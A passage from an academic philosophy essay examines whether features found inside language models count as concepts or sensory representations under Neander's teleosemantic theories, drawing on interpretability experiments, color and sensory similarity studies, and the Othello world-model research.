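The experiments on poetry come close to that test. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for the rhyme had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The planned word also affected the words before it, making "like" more likely in the middle of the line as part of a comparison that could end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead.

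When features for "rabbit" or "green" were injected at the planning stage in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. The "green" feature came from a different poem, where it had played the same planning role, and it is also active on the written word "green" in various contexts, including misspellings. So the same feature responds to a word in the text and helps the model plan a word it hasn't written yet. Hearing a phoneme has no obvious counterpart to this, although a person can imagine a sound.

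Planning features are a problem for any theory on which a state represents its cause. The word "rabbit" at the end of the line could not have caused the features that led the model to write it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty for accounts that define representation by information alone, since it isn't clear what sensory data an imagined scene would depend on.

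A planning feature also probably doesn't describe anything. It seems closer to an intention, or to the motor command that sets the angle of a wrist. Philosophers call such states directive, because they represent what is to be done. If the model plans "rabbit" but writes something else, its plan is unfulfilled but not false. CT assigns only descriptive contents, of the form *there's C*, so it would not apply to the feature in this role, though it might still apply when the same feature responds to the written word "green".

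### Recombination and reuse

Swapping Texas for California is a small case of recombination. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and could change parts of the task separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" made the model give a synonym of "small". Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot". The synonym swap needed about four times the normal strength. In the capitals experiment, some replacements that weren't US states also needed more strength. Evans's constraint doesn't allow for some combinations being harder than others, though people also find some thoughts easier than others.

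Behavioral tests, in which researchers train a model on a restricted set of sentences and test it on new combinations, have given mixed results. Millière and Buckner report that standard models were nearly perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures, such as using a word as an object after seeing it only as a subject, but failed almost completely at building new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Researchers later traced much of this failure to accidental patterns in the test materials, and removing those patterns improved performance.

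Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, doubts that language models can recombine items as people do. He argues that human language depends on formats with more than linear structure, while the architecture of these models supports linear formats at best. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models are sensitive to hierarchical structure, as when they continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" to agree with "keys". But a system can be sensitive to hierarchical structure without using a hierarchical format, so this evidence doesn't refute Klein.

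Reuse across tasks is easier to demonstrate. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other computes that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an interval of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, since the journal's founding year puts volume 36 at 1959 + 36. Replacing it with a feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

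This feature serves many tasks, but so does the circuit that adds digits in a pocket calculator, and few people would call either one a concept. The feature also seems unavailable to the model's explicit reasoning. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is the method schools teach but not the one it had used. In this respect the feature resembles a phoneme, which shapes what people hear but which they don't use to deliberate.

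### Features tied to strings and positions

Other features look less like concepts. Many respond to one particular word, and Lindsey and colleagues had to pick out the features for size and heat from many that seemed to be active simply on the words "small" and "hot". Features near the input and output are mostly specific to one language. The "rabbit" features were active only at the line break, and changing them at other positions had no effect on the rhyme. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

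We also can't show that any feature of a text-trained model is independent of input format in the way RAIN is, because all of the model's input is text. *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's book, argues that language models fail the test for having genuine concepts because they lack the experiential systems that human concepts connect to. This objection depends on how much of a concept consists in those connections, which psychologists disagree about in the case of the hammer.

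The tracing method gave its users satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried it on, and they published successful cases. The imitation network also copies the original imperfectly and leaves the attention mechanism unexplained, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the original model's output, such as "Sacramento". All of these prompts were text, but the results don't depend on the model having learned only from text.

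Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that findings like these undermine the picture of language models as mere imitators, but only within a theory of understanding, and they propose one with three levels. Similarly, the experiments show what a feature responds to and what it affects, but whether that makes it a concept depends on which signs one treats as requirements.

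### Several formats in one network

These results suggest that the answer differs from feature to feature. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* gives a general reason to expect this. A neural network can contain several kinds of representational vehicle with different formats, just as a language has words that refer to objects, sentences that can be true, and ways of marking a question or a command.

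Mallory distinguishes three formats of representation. In a nominal format, relations among the representations reflect nothing about what they represent, as with the numbers that some tokenizers assign to tokens. In an analogue format, the structure of the representations mirrors some structure in the world. A format is structural only if the system also uses relations among the vehicles to compute something about relations among the things represented.

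Attention is what makes structural representation possible in a language model. In the earlier toy table, the row for "cat" was (−1, 1) and the row for "rain" was (1, 1). Multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding the results gives

$$(-1 \times 1) + (1 \times 1) = 0$$

The dot product of the rows for "the" and "rain", (0, 2) and (1, 1), is 2. A real attention mechanism transforms the rows with learned weights before taking the dot product. The result depends on both rows, and it affects how much information passes from one token to another. If it corresponds to a relation between the things represented, then on Mallory's account the relation between the two rows is itself a vehicle. A researcher who labels directions one at a time would miss that relation.

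Mallory originally required each vehicle to match a different item, but has accepted Corey Maley's criticism that this wrongly rules out redundancy. On the revised view, a network could have two rain features with the same content.

The format of representations separates perception from thought less neatly in a language model than it might in people. On one common view, human perception is largely iconic or analogue, while thought is more like language and uses arbitrary symbols. A language model starts with arbitrary symbols, and any analogue structure appears afterwards. Judged by format alone, its input stage would be its most conceptual part, although that stage only matches strings.

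### Functions for concepts

Neander left concepts for others to explain, but teleosemantics offers ways to explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories suggests that evolution may directly ground the functions of sensory representations. Evolution could hardly have selected a representation of Texas, however, and the entry suggests that most concepts get their functions from learning or from the mechanisms that produce them.

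Millikan uses octopus camouflage as an example of something that gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. Mechanisms in the octopus's skin have the function of producing camouflage. On an unfamiliar seabed they may produce a pattern that no octopus has ever had, and the pattern still has the function of matching that seabed. In the same way, a mechanism that evolved to recognize faces can acquire the function of recognizing a particular new colleague.

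In a language model, a well-practiced feature might get its function from training, if training is the right kind of selection. A state that the model forms for the first time needs the octopus's kind of function. Suppose a user writes that it is raining in Vellmouth, an invented town. Training never adjusted the model for Vellmouth, but it may have favored layers that link any new name to the information about it in the text. Millière and Buckner report that models attach matching vectors to entities and their attributes, which would be a mechanism for this linking.

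CT needs no change to accommodate these functions. In *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Mendelovici and Bourget note that she was open-minded about what functions are, although she preferred to explain them by selection. CT's problem is the content it assigns. If training favored producing the Texas features in response to names of Texan places, CT implies that their content is *there's a mention of a Texan place*. That content is true of the Dallas prompt, but it isn't the concept TEXAS, which people use without claiming that Texas, or any mention of it, is present. A theory of concepts has to explain what a concept refers to and, separately, how it contributes to the truth or falsity of whole thoughts.

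A supplement to CT would also have to cover things that can't cause the states that represent them, such as tomorrow and unicorns. The words "tomorrow" and "unicorn" occur in training text, so a model can have the function of responding to them, but CT would then make the resulting states about the words. Quarks raise a different problem, because they are everywhere and so can't make the kind of difference that selection could favor responding to. The supplement would need another relation for these cases, plus accounts of how contents combine and of directive states such as planned words. Other naturalistic theories are no better off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out, none yet makes clear how people think about democracy or carburetors.

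In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Marc Artiga doubts that teleosemantics can be extended straightforwardly from animal signals to brain states. He starts from the pairing of a producer and a user, which he calls the sender and the receiver. This works for meerkat alarm calls, but brain states are harder because they have many connections, may lie far from any input or action, and often take part in feedback loops. Artiga proposes extending the theory with models of signaling from evolutionary game theory.

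Language models share most of these difficulties. The Texas features are connected to many others and don't correspond to any word in the prompt or the answer. Feedback is less of a problem, because information moves only forward through the layers and returns to the input only when the model processes a word it has just written. Artiga also argues that scientists can determine which part of a brain is the sender and which is the receiver, as in the debate over which of two face-processing areas feeds the other. Tracing and changing features allows similar tests in a model, with much finer control.

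Neander's two conditions allow four combinations, shown in the table below. A feature that responds to one string is the best candidate for a nonconceptual state, and the Texas features are among the better candidates for a conceptual one. The addition feature seems nonconceptual, but it is more like a step in a calculation than a perception. Whether each feature belongs in the upper or lower row depends on whether token embeddings are sensory.

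| | The feature is nonconceptual | The feature is conceptual |
|---|---|---|
| The model's input is sensory | CT applies if the feature is a perceptual state, as a string detector might be. It is silent about states that work like calculations or motor commands. | CT needs a supplement that explains how concepts get their content from perceptual states. If perception itself produces the concept, the formula assigns a content, but Neander did not defend that use. |
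| The model's input is not sensory | CT is silent, because the feature belongs to no sensory or perceptual system. | CT is silent, and a supplement could not start from the model's own perceptions, because it has none. |

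## Feature spaces that resemble sensory domains

CT assigns a content to one type of state at a time, but sensory states usually come in families. Hues form a circle, tones run from low to high, and a creature that can represent one hue or tone can usually represent many. Neander added a second formula for such families, which she called CDAT ("Causally Driven Analogs and Teleosemantics"). CDAT could matter for language models because models trained only on text arrange color words a little like people arrange colors.

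### Contents for a whole family

The mercury in a thermometer doesn't have to look or feel like a warm day to indicate one. What matches is the pattern of relations. A higher column goes with a higher temperature, and the column for 20 degrees comes between the columns for 10 and 30. This is second-order similarity, a match between relations among the states and relations among the things they stand for. When two families match in this way, each member of one is the analog of its counterpart in the other. CDAT uses this notion to assign contents:

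If an inner system has the function of responding to the members of an outer family by producing analogs of them, then each sensory-perceptual representation it produces represents the member it is an analog of.

The states must mirror certain external items, the system must produce the states in response to those items, and producing them this way must be its function. Where a sensory-perceptual representation meets these requirements, CDAT determines its content. Otherwise, CT does. The distality principle applies in both cases.

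One of Neander's main reasons for adding CDAT was to explain new contents. Selected functions come from past episodes, so CT gives no content to a state that no ancestor was ever in. The philosopher David Hume imagined someone who had seen every shade of blue except one and could still picture the missing shade. If a family of states gets its contents all at once, the missing shade's place among the other blues can determine what the corresponding state represents.

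### The interpolation problem

Mendelovici and Bourget argue in *Karen Neander’s A Mark of the Mental* that CDAT doesn't determine new contents after all. They imagine a system with five possible states that represents acceleration. Selection gave it the function of producing S1 when there is no acceleration, S2 for accelerations of up to 1 meter per second squared, and S5 for accelerations above 5. S3 and S4 never occurred while the system was acquiring its function. The two unused states have to share the range from 1 to 5, and many divisions of it keep all five states in order:

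| S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–5 | above 5 |
| 0 | 0–1 | 1–3 | 3–5 | above 5 |
| 0 | 0–1 | 1–4 | 4–5 | above 5 |

A rule that each step must cover an equal range would remove the choice between rows, but Neander allows an analog system to distort distances. This system must distort them, because S5 would begin at 3 if every step covered a range of 1. The system's history is therefore compatible with every row of the table, and CDAT gives no reason to prefer one row.

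A defender of Neander could deny Mendelovici and Bourget's assumption that S3 and S4 have definite contents. Perhaps S4 means only that the acceleration is somewhere between 1 and 5 and higher than S3 would indicate. That is still a content, since S4 would be mistaken if it occurred in a system at rest. But it is vaguer than Hume's example requires, because the person who pictures the missing blue seems to picture one particular shade.

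In *Kolors Without Colors*, Mendelovici and Bourget point out that how colors look doesn't match how surfaces reflect light, so our color states aren't analogs of the surface properties that cause them. Neander accepts this, so CDAT doesn't apply to human color vision and the contents of our color states have to come from CT. Neither formula then gives content to a state for Hume's missing shade of blue. Neander dismissed Hume's case as "too far-fetched to worry us", but her critics reply that some neon colors, and perhaps some ordinary ones, may never have occurred while human color vision was evolving.

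### Color and sound without eyes or ears

Researchers usually test for second-order similarity with representational similarity analysis. They measure the distances between every pair of a model's states and between every pair of the corresponding colors, then check how well the two lists agree. With fourteen colors, each list has 91 distances. They often measure the color distances in CIELAB, a set of three coordinates in which distances approximate how different two colors look to people.

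In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave color words to three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and compared the resulting activations with the CIELAB color space. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the match as modest but statistically significant. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), researchers have since reported related findings for other language models.

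Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison beyond color in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked three GPT models to rate how similar two stimuli were, averaged ten ratings per pair, and correlated the averages with human data. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples.

| Domain | Stimuli | Correlation with human data | Model |
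|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Color | 14 colors | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavors | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The human data for pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but its advantage over the other models was no larger for color than for pitch or taste. Every model's color correlation was above 0.6.

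However, these were the models' answers, and CDAT concerns their inner states. The prompts also identified each color by its hex code, such as FF0000 for red, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. A model could judge similarity partly by comparing those amounts, without having any states that form a color wheel.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave people's descriptions of colors to six models, five of them text-only, and compared the models' inner states at every layer with CIELAB. On their scale, a perfect match scores 1 and shuffled data score about 0. With samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models' best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and their last layers between 0.08 and 0.17. Peak scores were three to four times as high for descriptions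 that contained a basic color term, such as "bright red", as for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

In three of the five text-only models, the best score came from the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the description. So the closest thing to a color space in these models is largely a property of the embedding table.

Loyola and colleagues also found that descriptions of the same colors in different languages produced similar patterns in the early layers, and that the similarity usually declined in later ones. They conclude that the models share a geometry of color language rather than of color perception. They also argue that layers matching CIELAB more closely do better at color tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker, since only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they tested were statistically significant and chance alone would produce about 5%.

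### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 ordinary words with existing human ratings from two sources. The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, cover qualities such as how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, record how strongly people experience something through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. For example, one question asks how much a person experiences "flower" by smelling.

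Xu and colleagues used the agreement between one person and another as a benchmark for the models. The text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, showed no sign of falling short of it in 6 of 14 comparisons on the Glasgow scales, but they fell short in all 22 comparisons on the sensory and motor scales. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, met the benchmark in 10 of 14 comparisons on the Glasgow scales and 6 of 22 on the sensory and motor scales, all six by GPT-4.

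GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales that people's ratings link to vision, and the strength of this link explained about 70% of the variation in the improvement. The figure for Gemini's improvement over PaLM was 26%. This fits the idea that the newer models learned something from images that the older ones had not learned from text. But each pair of models also differed in other ways, and Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for color.

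All four models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what text can teach in principle. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models came closer to human ratings, although even the largest differed from people more than people differed from each other. A different problem with newer models is that they may have been trained on images or on the published norms. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used simple word embeddings to avoid both possibilities.

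Word embeddings contain more sensory information than Xu's results might suggest. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) predicted the Lancaster ratings of words from their embeddings, using 34,110 words and phrases. Their simplest method averaged the ratings of the five words with the closest embeddings. With Word2Vec embeddings, its average squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.028 for guessing the overall average every time. This method relies only on how the embeddings are arranged, so words that are close together in the space tend to have similar ratings.

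Their second experiment resembles a test of interpolation. They trained a small network to predict ratings from embeddings, applied it to invented words such as "crilollering", and had 281 students choose which invented words best suited each sense or body part. The network's predictions correlated significantly with the students' choices for 6 of the 11 scales, including hearing (0.69) and inner bodily sensation (0.73) but not smell or touch. So an unfamiliar word's embedding can fall in a position that fits people's judgments. But the network had learned from human ratings how to interpret positions in the embedding space, so its success doesn't show that the embeddings had that content beforehand.

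All of these ratings are also limited as evidence about CDAT, because they measure how strongly a word is associated with a sense. A high smell rating for "flower" means that people experience flowers by smelling them, but it does not distinguish the scent of a rose from that of a lily. A model could therefore match the norms perfectly and still have no states that mirror relations among smells.

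### Asking a model to see or hear

The experiment by Wang and colleagues examines the relations among particular scenes and sounds more directly. They gave the captions of 1,024 pictures to text-only models from the Qwen3 family and the pictures to a network trained only on images. They found each item's nearest neighbors in both systems and used the number of shared neighbors to measure how similar the two arrangements were. They did the same with recordings and a network trained on natural sounds.

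The caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a rice dish, illustrates how an instruction to imagine seeing brought the two arrangements closer. Without the instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbors included a lizard species and a cultural center in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described the fried rice and the omelette, and the nearest neighbors were other foods.

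The match improved only when the researchers averaged the model's states over text it generated after the prompt, typically 128 tokens. When they used only the states from reading the prompt, the same instruction made the match worse. Deleting sensory words from the generated text also reduced the match, as did adding ten random visual words to a caption, so the details had to suit the scene.

These results are good evidence that a model can learn from text which things look alike. But the model's own description of the dish, not a picture or plate of food, caused the states that resembled the image network's.

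### What the states are analogs of

CDAT requires that the items a system's states mirror are also the items the system responds to. A thermometer meets this requirement because it responds to temperature and its states mirror temperature. In a text-trained model, words cause the states, and the question is whether the states mirror words, colors or human judgments of color.

Colors are the least likely answer if they are ways surfaces reflect light. CIELAB describes how colors look to people, and human color states don't mirror reflectances. A feature space that matched CIELAB perfectly would therefore mirror human color vision but not reflectances. CT could still assign surface colors as contents, as it does for people, but only if the model had the function of responding to surfaces through text.

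Human judgments explain the similarities better than physical resemblance does. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT models, like Western listeners, rated two tones an octave apart as more similar than some tones closer in frequency. GPT-4 also divided blues more finely when prompted in Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. The octave evidence is not decisive, because tones an octave apart are also physically similar in that they share many overtones.

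But human judgments do not cause the model's states in the way CDAT requires. When someone types "turquoise", the model responds to the word, whether or not anyone is judging a color. Judgments did influence the training text, so a defender could say the model responds to those judgments through text. This reply has the same problem as the claim that the rain feature responds to rain, because training rewarded the model for predicting text, regardless of what the writer had seen.

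A model trained directly on human ratings is a more favorable case. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, which also accepts images, to reproduce Lancaster ratings. For 1,572 English words, the correlation between the word similarities implied by the model's ratings and those implied by the human ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 in English, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. Matching human judgments is plausibly a function of this model, because training adjusted it toward them. But it produces its ratings in response to words, while CDAT requires it to respond to the judgments that the ratings mirror.

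Words can play both roles, since a word causes the state and the states may mirror how words are used. "Turquoise" and "teal" would then have similar rows because they occur in similar contexts. Training could favor this arrangement because what the model learns about one word then helps it predict text containing the other. Mirroring word use would also explain why the best color match in several models is in the embedding table. If CDAT applies, the state for "turquoise" most likely represents the word, which is the content CT already gave it.

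One could instead drop the requirement that the two roles coincide, as Millikan's theory does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her theory with the honeybee dance. The length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and the bees that watch fly accordingly. The dance represents the nectar's position because past flights succeeded when this correspondence held. On such a view, a system can respond to one thing and mirror another, provided that something uses the correspondence.

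### Structure without perception

Williams considers whether a match of this kind could give a text-trained model contents about the world even if it has no senses. On this account, a representation needs a structural correspondence, a pairing of inner states with outer items in which relations among the states preserve relations among the items. Williams assumes, without defending it, that some developed version of this theory of mental representation is right, and asks what it implies for language models.

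The account offers a possible answer to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the speakers. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't know what "coconut" means, because it can't connect the signal with coconuts. Williams observes that their argument is most convincing if causes and information are the only sources of content. An octopus whose inner states had the structure of island life might represent the island by virtue of that structure.

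Structural resemblance alone cannot determine what a model's states represent, because many domains share the same structure. Suppose a model's states for "drizzle", "rain" and "downpour" lie in a line. The line matches three amounts of rain, but also a breeze, a wind and a gale, or any three prices. Richer structures fit fewer domains, but they can still match one domain in several ways. If hues formed a perfect circle, turning the circle by a third would map every hue onto another and preserve all the relations, so the structure could not determine which state represented red. Real color space is less regular, but the problem remains for any domain with such symmetries. And for any set of states, one can pick an equally large set of objects and define a relation among them that matches the relation among the states.

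In CDAT, causes remove much of this ambiguity, since the state for red is the one that red items produce. Williams does not require this causal link, so he needs another way to choose among correspondences. He adopts the widely held condition that the system must exploit the correspondence, and he divides it into two questions.

Causal sensitivity means that later processing depends on the relations among the states. The colors of neurons might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in neuron color, so those differences represent nothing. Success relevance means that the system does better at its tasks because the match holds. Distances in a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and the brain might even be sensitive to its inner distances, but the asteroids have nothing to do with why the frog catches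 flies.

Place cells in the rat hippocampus are a standard case that seems to meet both conditions. Cells for neighboring locations tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these links between cells to find a short path, which works because the links match the actual layout.

### Williams's reading of the evidence

Some experiments suggest that language models are sensitive to relations among their states. Williams describes one by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in which a model answered "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland, partly by adding a certain list of numbers to its activations. When the researchers added the same list while the model was processing "China", it tended toward "Beijing". This suggests that the relation between a country's state and its capital's state affects the answer, though the intervention had no effect in 37%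 of cases. Williams also cautions that sensitivity to one relation, such as a fixed offset, doesn't imply sensitivity to others, such as distance, which is the relation researchers have mostly measured for colors.

Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on the model's task. Following Nicholas Shea, Williams counts as successes the kinds of outcome that stabilized a system's behavior in the past. Pre-training stabilizes probable continuations of text, and Williams thinks fine-tuning on human feedback gives the model the further task of producing appropriate and true answers.

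He illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to name the capital. The task doesn't determine which correspondence a model exploits, though. A base model might infer the facts as a step toward predicting text, or it might rely on which city names usually accompany which country names.

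The problem that many domains share a structure is most serious when the domains are the world and text about it. Chance is unlikely to explain why a large number of words line up with the world. But the way people write about colors, countries and dates has much the same structure as the colors, countries and dates themselves, so a model that used only the statistics of language would also appear to mirror the world.

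Williams proposes separating the two with an intervention. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of states in one layer, first toward the structure of the world and then toward the structure of word use, and compare how much each change improved the model's performance. The test is possible only where the two structures differ. For instance, Australia's capital is Canberra, but the city most often mentioned with Australia is probably Sydney.

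The closest existing experiment is by Chen and colleagues, who identified directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Shifting the activations for a city away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped only slightly. Williams finds this suggestive but incomplete, because the researchers didn't compare the geographic structure with the structure of word use. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had been trained only to predict text. By Williams's standard, they should have measured how probable the right tokens became.

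Researchers could run the same test on colors. They could move the states for "orange" and "lime" toward the colors' positions in CIELAB, or toward positions based on word use, and see which helps more. Both words also name fruits, so their uses in text are probably more alike than the two colors are. Loyola and colleagues leave such interventions to future work, so the existing studies of color show only that a match exists.

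A result in favor of CIELAB would still leave open whether the features represent colors or human judgments of color. People who rate a model's answers about color reward what looks right to them, and CIELAB approximates their judgments. To separate the two, a test would need cases where how similar surfaces look to people differs from how similar the surfaces are, as with violet and red, and a task in which success meant getting the surfaces right.

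## Keeping the functions and dropping the limit to perception

Deleting "sensory-perceptual" from Neander's formula leaves roughly the theory that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first posted in 2023, published in final form in 2026). They keep teleosemantics' appeal to information and a history of selection but drop the requirement of a sensory system. They explain contents about the world mainly through causes and history, whereas Williams appealed to structural correspondence.

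### The two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know what connects a representation with the thing it represents, a connection they call referential grounding. They argue that a link to the senses does not explain it. Connecting the word "dog" with a mental image of a dog leaves open what makes the image about dogs. Neander would agree that the image needs an explanation, and CT is her explanation. So this argument shows that having senses isn't enough, but not that a system can do without them. For that they need a positive account, which comes to this:

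> An inner state is about something in the world if (1) it stands in an appropriate causal-informational relation to that thing, and (2) a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

The account also requires the system to use the state because of the information the state carries. It does not specify eyes, ears or any other source of input.

On their view, text-trained models meet the information condition because people who deal with the world wrote the text. The order of the verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" matches the order of the events, and the ways words occur together reflect regularities in what people describe. The link from rain to a model is indirect, but people rely on indirect links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*,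 the two authors accept that language models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on such links.

They also take a position on whether content can pass from people's minds into another system, a question Neander left open. They call a model's states about uranium non-basic, meaning that the states draw some of their content from other states that already have it. But the two conditions come from theories of basic content, the kind an edge detector in the visual system has without drawing on other states, and a model at the start of training has no states with content to build on. Whether the model's states have content therefore depends mostly on the selection condition, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also regard as much harder to meet than the other.

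### Fine-tuning for accuracy

A text-trained model's immediate task is to predict tokens, and success at it depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting tokens the model's proximate function. Its ultimate functions are what it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Their most direct argument that models have ultimate functions concerns preference tuning, the stage of fine-tuning that uses people's rankings of answers.

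Suppose that judges rank pairs of answers solely by accuracy. One common method, direct preference optimization, then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y*<sub>w</sub> the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. π gives the model's current probabilities, and π₀ gives its probabilities before this stage. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how far the model can drift from π₀. The quantity falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

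If a model tends to name Sydney as Australia's capital and the judges prefer "Canberra", preference tuning strengthens whatever states make "Canberra" more probable. On this account, those states acquire the function of tracking a fact about Australia, because carrying that information led to the preferred answers. A state can have this function and perform it badly, so a model that often invents facts may still have states about the world. On the same account, the other usual aims of preference tuning, helpfulness and harmlessness, also depend on how things are outside the text.

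Grindrod objects, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and not the reason language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and content are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive output without any. This answer seems right as far as it goes, but they acknowledge in a note that preference tuning supplies functions only in the domains where it emphasized accuracy. A model might therefore have states about capital cities but none about the weather.

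### Prediction in narrow domains

Their argument from pre-training is more tentative. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model can predict text with fewer learned associations by tracking the situation. Suppose there are 500 ways of reporting rain and 40 later words that rain makes more probable. Learning every pairing separately would take 500 × 40 = 20,000 associations. Linking each report to a single inner state, and that state to each later word, would take 500 + 40 = 540.

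The saving in associations doesn't settle what the inner state is about, because a state with the content *someone reports rain* would save exactly as many as a state about rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the claim to limited domains, where strict rules tie the text to the facts, and their main example is the Othello model.

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. It starts with four discs in the middle, so a game lasts at most 60 moves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of the same kind of model, describes one with eight layers and about 25 million weights, trained on 20 million artificial games in which a program chose legal moves at random. The random play makes the design cleaner because there was no strategy to learn, and only knowing which moves were legal helped to predict the next one.

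The model succeeded on openings withheld from its training, which suggested that it wasn't repeating memorized games. To find out what it was doing instead, Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Nonlinear probes, which can pick up complicated patterns, recovered the board well, while simpler linear ones did poorly. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board, so its later layers were using the information that the probes had found.

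In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found why the linear probes had failed. The model sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by color. A black disc that never flips is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe looking for a fixed direction for "black" gets contradictory evidence. Linear probes worked with the categories *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, and the researchers could flip a disc in the model's internal board by simple vector arithmetic.

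Later work has confirmed the basic result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linearly encoded board in a separately trained model and tested it by intervening at a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labeled examples, and their board features were highly similar. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the accepted picture as a two-step procedure in which the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

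This is about as good as evidence gets that a text-trained model computes something its input never states and then relies on it. It is weaker evidence about content, because the artificial games were not played on a physical board. The moves and the rules of Othello fully determine the position, so a feature for "D4 is mine" might represent a square on a board or a complicated property of the list of moves. No experiment on accurate transcripts could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would need transcripts that misreport real games, and the model could not detect the errors.

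Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument to examples in a prompt. If a user pairs color words with coordinates that specify the colors, success at continuing the list depends on the colors. They think the states the model forms to do this task may briefly acquire a function concerning those colors. The model's weights don't change during the task, so this process counts as selection only if choosing among activation patterns during processing counts as selection.

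### What training favors

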